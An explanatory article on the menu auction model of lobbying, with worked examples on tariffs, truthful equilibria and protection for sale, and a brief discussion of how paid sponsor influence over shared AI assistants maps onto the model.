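# Lobbying as a menu auction, and paid influence over shared AI assistants

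## What is a menu auction, and why is lobbying described as one?

A menu auction is a game theory model of how several parties use money to compete for influence over one decision-maker. Each party promises a payment for each possible decision. The decision-maker picks the one it likes best given these promises, and collects what each party promised for that decision. Economists have used the model since the 1980s, most famously to explain why governments protect some industries from foreign competition but not others.

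### One tariff and two lobbies

Suppose a minister has to set the tariff, or import tax, on foreign steel. Domestic steelmakers want a high tariff because it lets them charge more. Carmakers, who buy steel, want a low one. Each industry has a lobby with money to give, and the minister has an election campaign to pay for. The minister also cares, up to a point, about everyone else in the country, who will pay more for anything containing steel if the tariff is high.

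This example has only three possible tariffs, to keep the arithmetic short. The figures below are made up and are in millions of dollars. The column for harm to the public shows the smallest payment for which the minister would accept the harm each tariff does to ordinary people.

| Tariff on steel | Steel lobby offers | Car lobby offers | Harm to the public, as the minister weighs it | Net gain to the minister |
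|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 10 percent | 5 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 25 percent | 8 | 0 | 5 | 3 |

The minister picks the 10 percent tariff. The steel lobby pays the $5 million it promised for that tariff, and its larger offer for 25 percent lapses. The car lobby promised nothing for 10 percent, so it pays nothing.

Economists call the two lobbies principals, meaning parties that want a decision to go their way and offer something for it. The minister, who makes the decision, is the agent. Unlike an agent in the everyday sense, the minister works for neither lobby. When several principals try to influence the same agent, economists call it common agency. Dixit, Grossman and Helpman (1997), in *Common Agency and Coordination*, point to many cases in politics, such as legislators responding to voters, contributors and party officials at once, and several sovereign governments in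 the European Union dealing with one policy-making body in Brussels.

Each lobby's column in the table is its contribution schedule, which lists a payment for each decision the agent might take. This schedule is the lobby's menu, which gives the menu auction its name. The principals submit their schedules simultaneously and independently. The agent then picks a decision, and each principal pays what it offered for that decision. A lobby therefore has to consider what its rivals are probably offering and how the minister will respond to all the offers together when it writes its schedule.

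The offers in the table are not an equilibrium, because the steel lobby could have taken $1.5 million off both of its offers and still got its 10 percent tariff. An equilibrium is a set of schedules, together with a decision, at which no principal could gain by changing its own schedule while the others keep theirs. The steel lobby can cut its offers only so far, because the car lobby is offering $2 million for free trade. To beat that, steel must offer a little over $3 million for the 10 percent tariff. If the car lobby had offered nothing, a little over $1 million would have been enough. The car lobby's offer therefore costs the steel lobby about $2 million, even though the car lobby pays nothing. A menu auction can have many equilibria, and economists mostly work with the truthful equilibrium, in which each schedule reflects how much better or worse each decision is for the principal offering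 it.

### How it differs from a sale, and from a bribe

At an ordinary auction for a painting, the losing bidders leave no worse off than when they arrived. In the tariff case, the result affects the losers too. Carmakers who fail to get free trade will pay more for steel for as long as the tariff lasts, so it can be worth paying just to block it.

A menu auction can also have several winners, who all pay. If iron miners had offered another million for the 10 percent tariff, the minister would have collected from them as well as from the steelmakers. *Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) compares the game to a choice among public projects in which everybody states what they would contribute to each project, and the project with the largest total goes ahead.

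In the model, only organised groups can bid, meaning groups able to act together and submit a schedule. *Trade Wars and Trade Talks* (Grossman and Helpman, 1995) assumes that politicians will not take the time to hear offers from unorganised individuals, since each offer would probably be small. Such people "enter the political process only as voters". In the table, someone who buys a steel saucepan is counted only in the column for harm to the public, which is weighted by how much the minister cares about that harm.

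The comparison with bribery is less clear-cut. A plain bribe buys one act at one price. It fits into the model as a schedule with one positive entry and zeros everywhere else, and Bernheim and Whinston had bribes in mind from the start. A longer menu also puts a price on the alternatives, so the minister can weigh the steel lobby's offer for a moderate tariff against its offer for a steep one, while a rival offers money for a lower tariff. A contest between two parties who each wanted something more extreme can therefore end in a compromise such as 10 percent.

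Lobbying is also vaguer than bribery. Grossman and Helpman grant that contribution schedules will not be formal contracts and that lobbies will not often announce them explicitly. They argue that a government nonetheless knows that how it treats a lobby is related to how much it can expect from that lobby. This seems a fair description of much political giving, but it doesn't explain why a lobby would pay once it has got what it wanted. *Menu Auctions under Asymmetric Information* (Martimort and Stole, 2025) restates the basic game with enforceable payment schedules, but a minister could hardly take the steel lobby to court for unpaid campaign money. The lobby most plausibly keeps its word because it will want another favour next year.

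### Where the idea came from

Bernheim and Whinston began with large government construction projects, which often consist of several component contracts awarded together. A contractor may bid on more than one component, make its price depend on which others it wins, and quote different prices for different specifications. Most auction theory at the time dealt with a single, well-defined, indivisible object, so it did not fit these projects. Bernheim and Whinston instead let each bidder submit a menu of offers, one for each allocation the auctioneer might choose. They assumed that bidders know one another's costs and preferences, which they considered restrictive but often a good approximation in contracting.

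They noticed that the same mathematics fits any case in which one person has the power to make an important decision and the people it affects offer rewards to get their way. They called such cases economic influence, and their first examples are from everyday life. Waiters divide their limited attention among diners, so a regular may try to become known as someone whose tip depends on the service. The tip comes after the meal, so the regular, like a lobby, has to make a promise believable, and does so by coming back. An academic secretary works for several professors, each of whom may use favours or threats to get their work done sooner. Parents offer a university's admissions officials a large donation on the condition that their child is admitted.

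Bernheim and Whinston then turn to government, with examples of officials who take kickbacks for contracts and licences, and regulators who retire into well-paid jobs in the industry they regulated. They also cite ABSCAM, the FBI operation that caught members of Congress taking money. They suggest that we can think of the policymaker in such cases as auctioning off a complicated choice.

*Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston 1986), a second paper from the same year, supplied much of the vocabulary. It distinguishes two ways an agent can come to have several principals. Agency is delegated when the principals choose to hand a decision to the same party, as manufacturers do when they sell through one broker. It is intrinsic when the agent already holds the power and others try to influence how the agent uses it, as when state and federal governments both tax the same firm. Unlike in the auction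 paper, the principals cannot see what the agent does, so they must tie their payments to an outcome they can observe, such as sales. Bernheim and Whinston found that rivalry among the principals then adds further losses in exactly those cases where the hidden action would cause losses even if they cooperated.

A footnote in *Common Agency* mentions officeholders who let bribes or campaign contributions alter their votes, but it excludes such cases from the paper's scope because the people offering the money have no guaranteed power to impose terms and must bargain. Later work on lobbying still adopted the term "common agency" from this paper, along with the model from the paper on auctions.

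The model became famous through a 1994 application to trade politics, which replaced two older approaches. Grossman and Helpman describe both in *Trade Wars and Trade Talks*. In the first, developed by William Brock and Stephen Magee, a protectionist party and a free-trade party compete in an election. Each party commits to a platform, and lobbies then give money to help the party already on their side win. The second approach grew out of George Stigler and Sam Peltzman's work on regulation. In it, a government already in office weighs the support of favoured industries against the annoyance of voters. This approach expresses the trade-off as a formula without specifying what the lobbies do.

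Grossman and Helpman (1994), in *Protection for Sale*, combined the contributions from the first tradition with the government in office from the second, but in their model lobbies pay to change the policy itself. Politicians care about both the total contributions they collect and the welfare of voters, like the minister in the steel example. The model gives a formula that predicts how much protection each industry will get. Much of the model's appeal is that economists could compare this formula with real tariffs and other trade barriers.

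*Special Interest Groups and Economic Policy* (Grossman and Helpman, 2000) reports that political action committees, through which American interest groups fund candidates, gave congressional candidates under $23 million in the 1975–6 election cycle and over $430 million twenty years later. These figures show that the groups thought giving was worthwhile, but not what they got for it. Lobbies that only wanted to help friendly candidates win, as in Brock and Magee's account, would produce similar figures.

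Researchers have since applied the model well beyond trade. Martimort and Stole call its truthful equilibrium a workhorse and list uses in public finance, industrial organisation and environmental economics, among other fields. They say it is widely used partly because it stays simple even in settings that look very complicated at first.

### Why an AI assistant raises the same question

An AI assistant is a system, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, that answers questions or carries out tasks for a large number of people. One person asks it which running shoes to buy, another whether a mortgage is a good deal, and a third what a steel tariff would do to the price of cars. The answers affect how people spend their money and sometimes what they think, so a shoe company, a bank and a steel lobby would each have reason to pay for answers that favor them. ChatGPT already shows ads alongside its answers.

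With AI assistants, a sponsor is anyone who pays to affect what an assistant shows, says or does, and sponsors play the role of the lobbies. The provider, the company that runs the assistant and can take the money, plays the role of the minister. Economists call this role the "agent", a usage unrelated to the software industry's term for a program that acts on its own. Users, like the buyers of saucepans, submit no schedule, and they count to the extent that the provider cares about them or fears losing them.

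The menu auction model does not fit AI assistants perfectly. A tariff is one public number that a carmaker can look up, but an assistant gives different answers to different people, mostly in private, so a sponsor may find it hard to check that it got what it paid for. In that respect, the sponsor is closer to the principals in *Common Agency*, who see only outcomes, than to the two lobbies. Users can also switch to a rival assistant more easily than citizens can leave a country. A provider can refuse to sell influence and promise its users that payments do not change the answers.

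Does lobbying really work like a menu auction, with policies determined by the offers and by politicians' concern for the public? And if sponsors can bid to influence how an AI assistant shared by very many people behaves, whose wishes does the menu auction model imply the assistant would serve?

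## How does a menu auction settle the decision and the payments?

The rules of a menu auction can be written as a short formula. Call the agent's decision s, which might be a 10 percent tariff. It brings principal i, or bidder i, a benefit worth gᵢ(s) dollars, and principal i has offered fᵢ(s) dollars for it. Offers can be zero but not negative, so a principal can't charge the agent for decisions it dislikes. The decision also costs the agent d(s) dollars. For the minister in the steel example, d(s) is the harm to the public, as the minister weighs it. The agent picks the decision that makes

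f₁(s) + f₂(s) + … − d(s)

as large as possible, and principal i is left with gᵢ(s) − fᵢ(s).

In equilibrium no principal pays more than it has to. For every principal that pays something, there must be a fallback decision that this principal offers nothing for and that the agent likes exactly as much as the one it takes. Without a fallback, the principal could lower its offers slightly and still get the decision it wants. Equivalently, as Dixit and colleagues put it, the agent ends up exactly as well off as if any one principal had offered nothing and the others had kept their schedules the same. In the steel example, the minister's net gain is therefore $2 million, the car lobby's offer for free trade.

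### One object, two parts, two bidders

Bernheim and Whinston introduce the game with the example of a seller whose object can be split into two parts. The seller doesn't care who gets what, so d(s) is zero for every allocation. Bidders A and B can each bid separately on part 1, part 2 and the whole object.

| | Worth to A | Worth to B |
|---|---|---|
| Part 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Part 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Whole object | 8 | 7 |

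The best split gives part 1 to A and part 2 to B, for a total benefit of 12. The reverse split is worth 10, and giving everything to A is worth 8. Bernheim and Whinston list six equilibria, and there are more.

| | A's offers (part 1, part 2, whole) | B's offers (part 1, part 2, whole) | Who gets what | A keeps | B keeps | Seller gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | 0, 0, 7 | 0, 0, 7 | A gets everything | 1 | 0 | 7 |
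| (b) | 0, 3, 6 | 3, 0, 6 | A gets part 2, B gets part 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| (c) | 2, 3, 6 | 3, 2, 6 | A gets part 2, B gets part 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| (d) | 0, 2, 5 | 3, 0, 5 | A gets part 2, B gets part 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| (e) | 5, 0, 7 | 0, 2, 7 | A gets part 1, B gets part 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| (f) | 1, 0, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | A gets part 1, B gets part 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

Four of the six waste value, and it isn't obvious why the bidders accept this. In (a), if A tries to buy only part 1, the seller compares A's bid with B's 7 for the whole object, because B has offered nothing for part 2 on its own. A would have to pay 7 for a part worth 6 to it, so it does better to pay 7 for the whole object, which is worth 8 to it. Similarly, B can't gain by bidding for part 2 alone, because A has offered nothing for part 1 on its own.

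Equilibrium (c) is more surprising, because both bidders make an offer on everything and the parts still go to the wrong bidders. A pays 3 for part 2 and keeps 2. To move the seller to the better split, A would have to raise its bid for part 1 to 4, which together with B's 2 for part 2 would match the 6 the seller already gets. A would then keep 6 − 4 = 2, the same as now. B bids too little for part 2 to give A a reason to bid more for part 1, and A bids too little for part 1 to give B a reason to bid more for part 2.

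Bernheim and Whinston attribute the waste to a norm about which options get serious offers. If a contractor expects its rivals to treat a building project as one indivisible job, it will too, even when everyone knows the project could be split. They find that a little uncertainty doesn't reliably break the norm, although a bidder who thinks its rival might bid on every option has some reason to do the same. The bad equilibria pass a standard test in which players occasionally make mistakes, and the same problem would persist if the bidders were unsure of each other's preferences.

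### Truthful offers

Equilibrium (f) is the only one of the six in which each bidder in effect chooses a fixed amount to keep and offers the seller the rest of what each option is worth to it. A keeps 5, so it offers 1 for part 1, which it values at 6, 3 for the whole object, which it values at 8, and nothing for part 2, which it values at 5. B does the same but keeps 4.

Bernheim and Whinston call such a schedule truthful. The principal fixes an amount n to keep, and for every decision it offers g(s) − n, or zero where that would be negative. It is then equally happy with every decision it has offered money for, and no happier with any decision it has offered nothing for. Among the decisions it offers money for, its offers differ by exactly as much as its values do. For example, A values the whole object 2 more than part 1 and offers exactly 2 more for it, but doesn't reveal or hand over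 the 5 it keeps. In a truthful equilibrium, every principal's schedule is truthful relative to the decision the agent actually takes.

One reason to expect truthful bids is that bidders lose nothing by making them, as Bernheim and Whinston's first theorem shows. Whatever the other bidders offer, at least one of a bidder's best replies is truthful. Any best reply can be rewritten as a truthful schedule that keeps the same offer for the winning decision. If the agent still takes that decision, the outcome is the same. If the agent switches, the rewritten schedule must offer more for the new decision than the old schedule did. That offer is above zero, so by construction the bidder keeps as much under the new decision as under the old one.

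Bernheim and Whinston's second theorem is that the agent in any truthful equilibrium takes the decision with the largest joint payoff, which is everyone's benefits added together minus the agent's cost. Suppose the agent were about to take a decision with a joint payoff of 10 when another would yield 12. Truthful offers rise by at least as much as the bidders' benefits do, so the agent would gain at least 2 by switching. This happens even though the bidders and the agent each pursue only their own interests. Bernheim and Whinston also prove that a truthful equilibrium always exists, which they found more surprising because a tiny change in one offer can switch the agent's decision.

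The third theorem covers bidders who can talk to one another but can't sign binding agreements. A group of them might plan to change their offers together, but nothing forces them to follow through. Bernheim and Whinston therefore count a plan as credible only if no smaller group within it would want to break away under a credible plan of its own. An equilibrium that no credible plan can upset is coalition-proof. They prove that every truthful equilibrium is coalition-proof, and that any coalition-proof equilibrium leaves the bidders with the same amounts as some truthful one. With two bidders, an equilibrium is coalition-proof exactly when no other equilibrium makes one bidder better off without making the other worse off. A and B both gain by moving from (a), (b), (c) or (d) to (f). If they move from (e) to (f), A gains 4 and B loses nothing.

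The seller loses from these conversations, since it earns 3 in the truthful equilibrium and between 5 and 7 in the other five. *Menu auctions with non-transferable utilities and budget constraints* (Ko, 2011) gives the general result that truthful equilibria are the best the bidders can do without prompting the agent and some of the bidders to strike a better deal among themselves. So when economists assume a truthful equilibrium, as they do in most work on lobbying, they also assume that the lobbies get their influence fairly cheaply.

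### What each bidder keeps

These theorems let us work out each party's payoff without solving for the schedules. Any group of bidders, including a group of one, can keep at most the largest joint payoff available to the agent and all the bidders, minus the largest joint payoff that would be available to the agent and the remaining bidders if the group did not exist. In a truthful equilibrium, each bidder keeps as much as these limits allow, given what the others keep.

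In the example, the joint payoff is 12 with both bidders and 7 with B alone, so A keeps 5. With A alone it is 8, so B keeps 4. This means each bidder pays for the harm it does to the other. Without A, B would get the whole object, worth 7 to it, but with A there B gets a part worth 6, so A pays the difference of 1. With two bidders, the Groves–Clarke mechanism, a well-known scheme for getting people to reveal what a public project is worth to them, leaves each with the same amount as the menu auction does. Under Groves–Clarke, reporting its true value is a bidder's best choice whatever the others do, because its own report never sets the price it pays. In a menu auction a bidder pays what it offers, so how much it should hold back depends on its rivals.

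To find a proper equilibrium in the steel example, suppose, again with made-up figures, that the steelmakers gain $6 million from a 10 percent tariff, $9 million from a 25 percent tariff and nothing from free trade. The carmakers gain $4 million from free trade, $2 million from the 10 percent tariff and nothing from the 25 percent tariff. After subtracting the minister's cost, the joint payoffs are $4 million for no tariff, $7 million for 10 percent and $4 million for 25 percent, so the minister chooses 10 percent. Without the steel lobby, the minister and the carmakers could get at most $4 million, so the steelmakers keep the other $3 million of the joint payoff and pay the remaining $3 million of their gain to the minister. Without the car lobby, the minister and the steelmakers could get at most $5 million, so the carmakers keep $2 million. That is their full gain from the 10 percent tariff,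 so they pay nothing.

With three bidders, the limits can leave room for bargaining, as in this example from Bernheim and Whinston, where the agent again cares only about the money.

| | Bidder 1 | Bidder 2 | Bidder 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First decision | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Second decision | 16 | 13 | 0 | 29 |
| Third decision | 0 | 0 | 13 | 13 |

The agent takes the first decision, which is worth 10 to each bidder and 30 in total. Without bidder 3, the others could have had 29 between them, so bidder 3 keeps 1 and pays 9. Bidders 1 and 2 together can keep 17, since the best available without them is 13. They pay 3 between them, and the theory doesn't determine how they split it. Bidder 3 therefore pays three times as much as the other two combined for the same individual benefit.

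This game also has a bad equilibrium of the kind that coalition-proofness rules out. Bidder 3 offers 13 for the third decision, bidder 2 matches it with 13 for the second, and bidder 1 offers nothing and gets the second decision without paying. Bidders 2 and 3 both get zero. If they talked, each could offer 3 for the first decision and 6 for its own favourite. The agent would then take the first decision, each of them would keep 7, and neither could gain by going back on the plan.

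### Who has influence, and who gains from it

In the basic model, the agent treats every dollar of benefit alike, whoever receives it, so no lobby's benefits carry extra weight. That changes when some principals can reward the agent at lower cost than others. Suppose the steel lobby can provide something, perhaps volunteers at election time, that is worth $3 to the minister for every $1 it costs the lobby. Bernheim and Whinston show that the agent then acts as if the steel lobby's benefits were three times as large. In the example, the joint payoff after this weighting is 19 for the 10 percent tariff and 22 for the 25 percent tariff, so the minister now picks the 25 percent tariff, even though the harm each tariff does to the public and the carmakers is the same as before.

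By contrast, when a party cares more about something the agent isn't going to choose, its rival pays more and the party itself gains nothing. In the example of the object in two parts, suppose the whole object becomes worth 9 to B instead of 7. The best split is still the one worth 12, so the decision stays the same. B still keeps 4, because what B keeps depends on how well the seller could do without B. But A now keeps only 12 − 9 = 3, so its payment to the seller rises from 1 to 3. Caring more can help a party if it cares enough to change the decision.

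The agent gains when the bidders disagree. With two bidders and an agent who has no preferences of its own, the agent earns the first bidder's benefit from its favourite decision, plus the second bidder's benefit from its favourite, minus their total benefit from the decision taken. It therefore earns nothing if both have the same favourite, and the whole sum if they are competing for a fixed sum. *An optimal auction perspective on lobbying* (Boylan, 1995) gives an example in which two lobbies end up worse off than if they could not lobby at all. Each lobby has a favourite policy that is worth 3 to it and −100 to the other, and a third policy is worth zero to both. The official picks the third policy and collects 3 from each lobby, because a lobby that stopped paying for that policy would get the other lobby's favourite.

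Dixit and colleagues found the same trap in a model where lobbies ask the government for plain cash transfers. A lone lobby that can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer keeps the entire gain from its relationship with the government, but with two or more lobbies, the government keeps it all. If one lobby stops paying, the government cuts that lobby's transfer and gives the money to another, which hands the full amount back as contributions. No lobby can hurt the government by leaving, so none has any bargaining power, and all of them would do better if they could agree in advance not to lobby for transfers. Lobbies can keep some of the gain when the government has only less efficient instruments, such as tariffs or production subsidies, because replacing a lost contributor then distorts the economy further.

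Rivals can also end up colluding without agreeing to anything. Bernheim and Whinston consider competing firms that all sell through one broker. If each firm pays the broker a commission equal to its price minus its cost of making one more unit, the broker will choose the marketing effort that maximises the firms' combined profits. Each firm chooses its commission separately and pays only for its own sales, so this looks like competition from the outside.

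These results all describe what is best for the bidders and the agent together. People outside the game count only through the agent's cost d(s). Dixit and colleagues prove that if the government gives some weight to everybody's welfare, it will choose a policy that economists call efficient, meaning that nobody could be made better off without making someone else worse off. This guarantee is weak, because an efficient policy can still push unorganised groups down to bare subsistence. They point out that this would happen in the basic model, where an extra dollar matters as much to a poor person as to a rich one, if the government could move money around at no cost.

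### Where the theory is weakest

The efficient result depends on choosing one equilibrium out of many, and the case for that choice is good but not conclusive. Truthful offers are simple, and a bidder loses nothing by making them, but many other offers would serve it equally well. Coalition-proofness is a better reason, but it assumes the bidders can talk to each other. A handful of trade associations with offices in the same capital can do that, but it's harder to believe that thousands of bidders who have never met could.

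An offer can affect what others pay even if the seller rejects it. In equilibrium (e), B offers 7 for the whole object, its full value to B, and the seller doesn't accept, but the offer still forces A to pay 5 for part 1. *Decomposing Common Agency* (Feng, 2026) studies a related game in which each principal controls its own outcome and cares only about that one, such as rival firms selling to the same customer. Feng's method breaks the game into separate problems with one principal each. When the agent is never indifferent between two options, the method finds every equilibrium except those that depend on menu items no one chooses. Feng calls these items "strategic shields" because they stop a rival from making a change that would otherwise benefit it. The setting differs from Bernheim and Whinston's, but in both games a list of the payments made would leave out some of the offers that determined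 them.

Boylan questions the menu auction's rules, because economists have modelled lobbying as several kinds of auction and the predictions differ. In the example with the harmless policy, if each lobby could name only one policy and one price, the official would pick one of the two damaging policies and collect 103, because each lobby would pay that much to gain 3 and avoid losing 100. A menu makes the compromise possible by letting each lobby bid on more than one policy. But Boylan also finds that if the official could design the auction to raise as much as possible, the policy would be the same as in a menu auction, and only the contributions would be larger. So the prediction about policy may be more reliable than the one about money.

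A more serious objection is that the model assumes everyone has more information than they do in practice. Lobbies rarely know how much a minister cares about the public. Martimort and Stole work out what happens when only the minister knows their own preferences. A lobby that offers enough to win over a reluctant minister will overpay a willing one, so it scales back its offers, paying less for each step in its direction than that step is worth to it. Each lobby ignores how this affects the others, so the decision is less efficient than it would be if the lobbies acted as one. As the number of lobbies grows without limit, they may have no joint influence at all.

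Martimort and Stole illustrate the effect on opposed lobbies with a legislator who divides a budget between two groups. The legislator leans towards one of them, and a dollar is worth the same to both. With full information, the two groups' lobbying cancels out, and the legislator divides the money as it would have with no lobbying. If only the legislator knows which way it leans, each group is less eager to bid for a legislator who leans the other way, because it wants to avoid overpaying one who is already on its side. The split becomes more lopsided and the legislator earns less. In some equilibria, neither lobby pays for policies in the middle, so the legislator chooses policies on either side that pay well. This is a political version of Bernheim and Whinston's problem of options without serious offers.

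Some of the original theory survives, but not the claim that the result is efficient. Martimort and Stole single out a continuous, easily calculated equilibrium in which each offer tracks the principal's benefit, less an allowance for the risk of overpaying. The agent still acts as if it were maximising a sum of everyone's interests, but with these reduced benefits in place of the true ones.

Hidden effort causes a similar problem. In Lefebvre and Martimort's *Reform for Sale*, lobbies want to influence how hard a policy-maker works to pass a reform, but they can't observe that effort. The equilibrium would still be efficient if the policy-maker could be made to compensate a lobby that the reform hurts. When payments can only go from lobbies to the policy-maker, the offers no longer reflect what the lobbies want, and the only remaining equilibrium is inefficient.

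Dixit and colleagues allow for caps on what a bidder can pay, and conclude that truthful equilibria are still efficient. Ko shows that under their definition the game can have no equilibrium. Suppose two bidders disagree about two options. Each values its own favourite at 6 and the other option at 1, and neither can pay more than 2. Both bid 2, so the agent is indifferent. Under Dixit and colleagues' definition, a losing bidder may assume that the agent will break the tie in its favour, so whichever option the agent takes, the loser wants to change something. Ko fixes this by counting a change as worthwhile only if the bidder has money left to break the tie. Either option can then be the outcome. This would still be true if one bidder valued its favourite at 60, because it still couldn't pay more than 2.

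Caps on payments can waste value even when the bidders don't disagree. In another of Ko's examples, bidder 1 gets 6 from either option. Bidder 2 gets 6 from the first option and 1 from the second, while the agent prefers the second by 2. Bidder 2 offers its limit of 2 for the first option, which makes the agent indifferent. The agent may then choose the second option, although the first would leave bidder 2 better off by 3 and nobody worse off. Bidder 2 has no money left to break the tie, and bidder 1 has money but no reason to spend it. This equilibrium is truthful and, under Ko's definitions, coalition-proof, so those properties no longer guarantee efficiency. The full set of results holds again if every bidder can pay enough, which for Ko means that paying the maximum for any option would leave the bidder worse off than getting its worst option for free. Large companies may well meet that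 condition when the stakes are modest, but they may not be allowed to where the law limits contributions, as it does in the United States.

The hardest assumption to defend is that every offer on the menu is binding. The hope of future favours can keep a lobby honest about offers that the agent accepts, since the agent can see whether the money arrives. It works less well for offers that the agent rejects. The car lobby's offer pushes up the steel lobby's price, but the minister never chooses free trade, so nobody finds out whether the car lobby would have paid. If the minister doubts that it would, the steel lobby's price falls. The ability to commit also determines how the gains are shared. Dixit and colleagues note that their lone lobby keeps all the gains only because it can make a final offer and stick to it. If the two sides bargained instead, the government would get a share too.

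## Who gets protected when trade policy is for sale?

In the protection-for-sale model, industries with lobbies get tariffs. Industries without lobbies do worse than under free trade, because the government subsidises the imports they compete with. Grossman and Helpman derive this result by applying the menu auction to a simple model economy, where what each lobby's members own and buy determines what they would offer for any tariff.

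### A small economy with capital that can't move

The country is too small for its tariffs to affect world prices. One good needs only labour, and this sets the wage for the whole economy. Every other good also needs specific capital, an input that is useless in any other industry, such as the machines in a shoe factory. The amount of this capital is fixed, so when the price of shoes rises, the owners of shoe factories collect the gain. Shoe workers don't, because people from other industries would do their jobs for the usual wage.

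Everyone has the same tastes and buys some of every good. Nobody owns more than one kind of specific capital, and some people own none. The government can tax or subsidise imports and exports, but it can't hand money to particular groups. It shares any tariff revenue equally among all citizens, who also share the cost of any subsidies.

The model takes as given that owners have formed lobbies in some industries and not in others. Each lobby wants its members to be as well off as possible in total. Because those members are shoppers as well as owners, a shoe lobby wants high prices for shoes and low prices for other goods, such as hats.

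The government maximises the contributions it collects plus *a* times general welfare, where *a* is the welfare weight and general welfare is the sum of everyone's welfare before subtracting contributions. In the steel example, the column for harm to the public was the actual harm multiplied by *a*.

*Special interest groups and endogenous policies* (Oljemark, 2009) shows that, because a contribution also takes a dollar away from a citizen, *a* is the value a politician puts on a dollar in the public's hands, divided by the extra value the politician puts on a dollar in the campaign fund. If *a* is 1, the politician values the campaign dollar twice as much. If *a* is 49, the politician values it only about 2 percent more. The model assumes that politicians always value the campaign dollar more, which Oljemark considers open to question.

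### Why organised people count for more

In a truthful equilibrium, if a change in policy makes a lobby's members a dollar better off, the lobby's offer rises by a dollar. The government receives that dollar and also counts the members' gain as part of general welfare, so it values a dollar of benefit to an organised person at 1 + *a* and a dollar of benefit to anyone else at *a*.

The government therefore acts as if it were maximising everyone's welfare, but with extra weight on people in lobbies. If *a* is 1, they count twice as much as other people. If *a* is 49, the ratio is 50 to 49. Grossman and Helpman can derive the tariffs without assuming full truthfulness. Each lobby's offers only have to track its members' gains for small changes around the policy the government chooses.

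### How high does the tariff go?

Suppose, with made-up figures, that the country's factories make 60 million pairs of shoes a year whatever the price. Foreign shoes cost $20 at the border, and imports fall by 2 million pairs for every dollar added to the price. With a $10 tariff, shoes sell for $30, and people buy 100 million pairs, of which 40 million are imported. Half the population belongs to lobbies, including every shoe factory owner, and *a* is 1.

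The minister is considering adding another ten cents to the tariff. The table shows the effects in millions of dollars.

| Effect of another ten cents | Whole country | People in lobbies |
|---|---|---|
| Factory owners earn more on 60 million pairs | +6 | +6 |
| Shoppers pay more for 100 million pairs | −10 | −5 |
| The treasury collects more on 40 million imported pairs | +4 | +2 |
| The treasury loses the $10 tariff on 200,000 pairs no longer imported | −2 | −1 |
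| Total | −2 | +2 |

The lobbies would pay $2 million more for the increase, which would reduce general welfare by $2 million. With *a* at 1, these cancel out, so the minister stops at $10. At a lower tariff, the loss in the fourth row would be smaller, and the minister would still gain by raising the tariff.

The first three rows add up to zero for the country as a whole. They describe a transfer of $6 million from everyone to the factory owners. The fourth row is pure waste, since people give up shoes that they valued at more than the $20 it cost to import them. The tariff rises until the government's gain from the transfer equals its loss from the waste:

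(I − α_L) × output = (a + α_L) × tariff in dollars × imports lost per dollar

Here *I* is 1 if the industry has a lobby and 0 if it doesn't, and α_L is the share of the population in lobbies. In the shoe example both sides equal 30. The left side subtracts α_L because people in lobbies also pay for half of the transfer to the shoe factories, and the right side includes α_L because they also bear half of the waste.

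Economists usually write the result in terms of percentages:

t/(1 + t) = [(I − α_L)/(a + α_L)] × (z/e)

- *t* is the tariff as a share of the world price. For shoes it is 10/20, or 50 percent, and *t*/(1 + *t*) is the tariff's share of the price in the shops, which is 10/30.
- *z* is domestic output divided by imports, or 60/40 = 1.5.
- *e* is the import-demand elasticity, the percentage by which imports fall when the price rises by 1 percent. It is also 1.5 for shoes, because ten cents is a third of a percent of the price and it cuts imports by half a percent.

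So *z*/*e* is 1 for shoes, and the formula gives (0.5/1.5) × 1 = 1/3, or a tariff of 50 percent. For an industry with the same *z*/*e* but no lobby, it gives −1/3, or an import subsidy of 25 percent. The ratio *z*/*e* depends on the tariff, because a higher price cuts imports. The next table therefore compares industries that all end up with a ratio of 1, and it assumes that half the population is in lobbies.

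| | *a* = 1 | *a* = 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry with a lobby | 50% tariff | 1% tariff |
| Industry without a lobby | 25% import subsidy | 1% import subsidy |

The import subsidy arises even though nobody has lobbied for it by name. People in lobbies buy the product but own none of the factories that make it, so their lobbies offer more for policies that make it cheaper. The factory owners lose, and they have no lobby to make a counter-offer.

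### What makes an industry a winner

Goldberg and Maggi (1999), in *Protection for Sale: An Empirical Investigation*, point out that under the formula, differences in protection between industries should depend on only three things: whether the industry has a lobby, its ratio of output to imports, and its import elasticity. The formula doesn't include the number of jobs at risk or the unemployment rate.

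Among industries with lobbies, those facing the least import competition get the most protection. An industry with more output gains more from the higher price a tariff brings, and a tariff wastes less when imports are small. This contradicts the common idea that governments protect the industries hit hardest by imports. Among industries without lobbies, those with more output face a larger import subsidy, so those facing the most import competition suffer least.

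Tariffs and subsidies also depend on the share of people in lobbies. As that share rises, lobbies win less for their members and the people still left out lose more, because every lobby's members also buy other industries' products. Suppose lobbies represented 90 percent of the population instead of 50 percent, with *a* and *z*/*e* still at 1. An organised industry's tariff would fall from 50 percent to about 6 percent, since nearly everyone paying for it would now have a lobby bidding against it. The import subsidy in an unorganised industry would rise from 25 percent to about 32 percent.

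The same reasoning applies to exports. Exporters with a lobby get a subsidy, and those without one pay a tax unless the law prohibits it, as the US Constitution does.

A country large enough to affect world prices has another reason to tax trade, because its tariff forces foreign sellers to lower their prices. Grossman and Helpman show that this effect adds one divided by the elasticity of foreign supply to the tariff, so an elasticity of 5 would add 20 percentage points. A government that cared nothing for the public might still use this power over prices, since people in lobbies share the gain. Grossman and Helpman also consider foreign lobbies that can contribute to the home government, and find that they would push the tariff down. Their main model leaves out such lobbies because politicians often view foreign money as tainted.

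### What the lobbies pay

The formula gives the tariffs but not the contributions, which depend on what the government would do if a lobby stopped paying. The example below adds a hat industry with the same figures as the shoe industry. Half the population owns the hat factories, the other half owns the shoe factories, and *a* is still 1. Amounts are in millions of dollars, compared with free trade and no lobbying.

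| Who has a lobby | Policy | Hat owners, after contributions | Shoe owners, after contributions | Contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Free trade | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hat owners only | $10 tariff on hats, $10 subsidy on imported shoes | +300 | −700 | 200 |
| Both | Free trade | −300 | −300 | 600 |

With no lobbies, *I* and α_L are both zero, so the formula gives free trade. Nobody offers the government anything, so it does what is best for the public.

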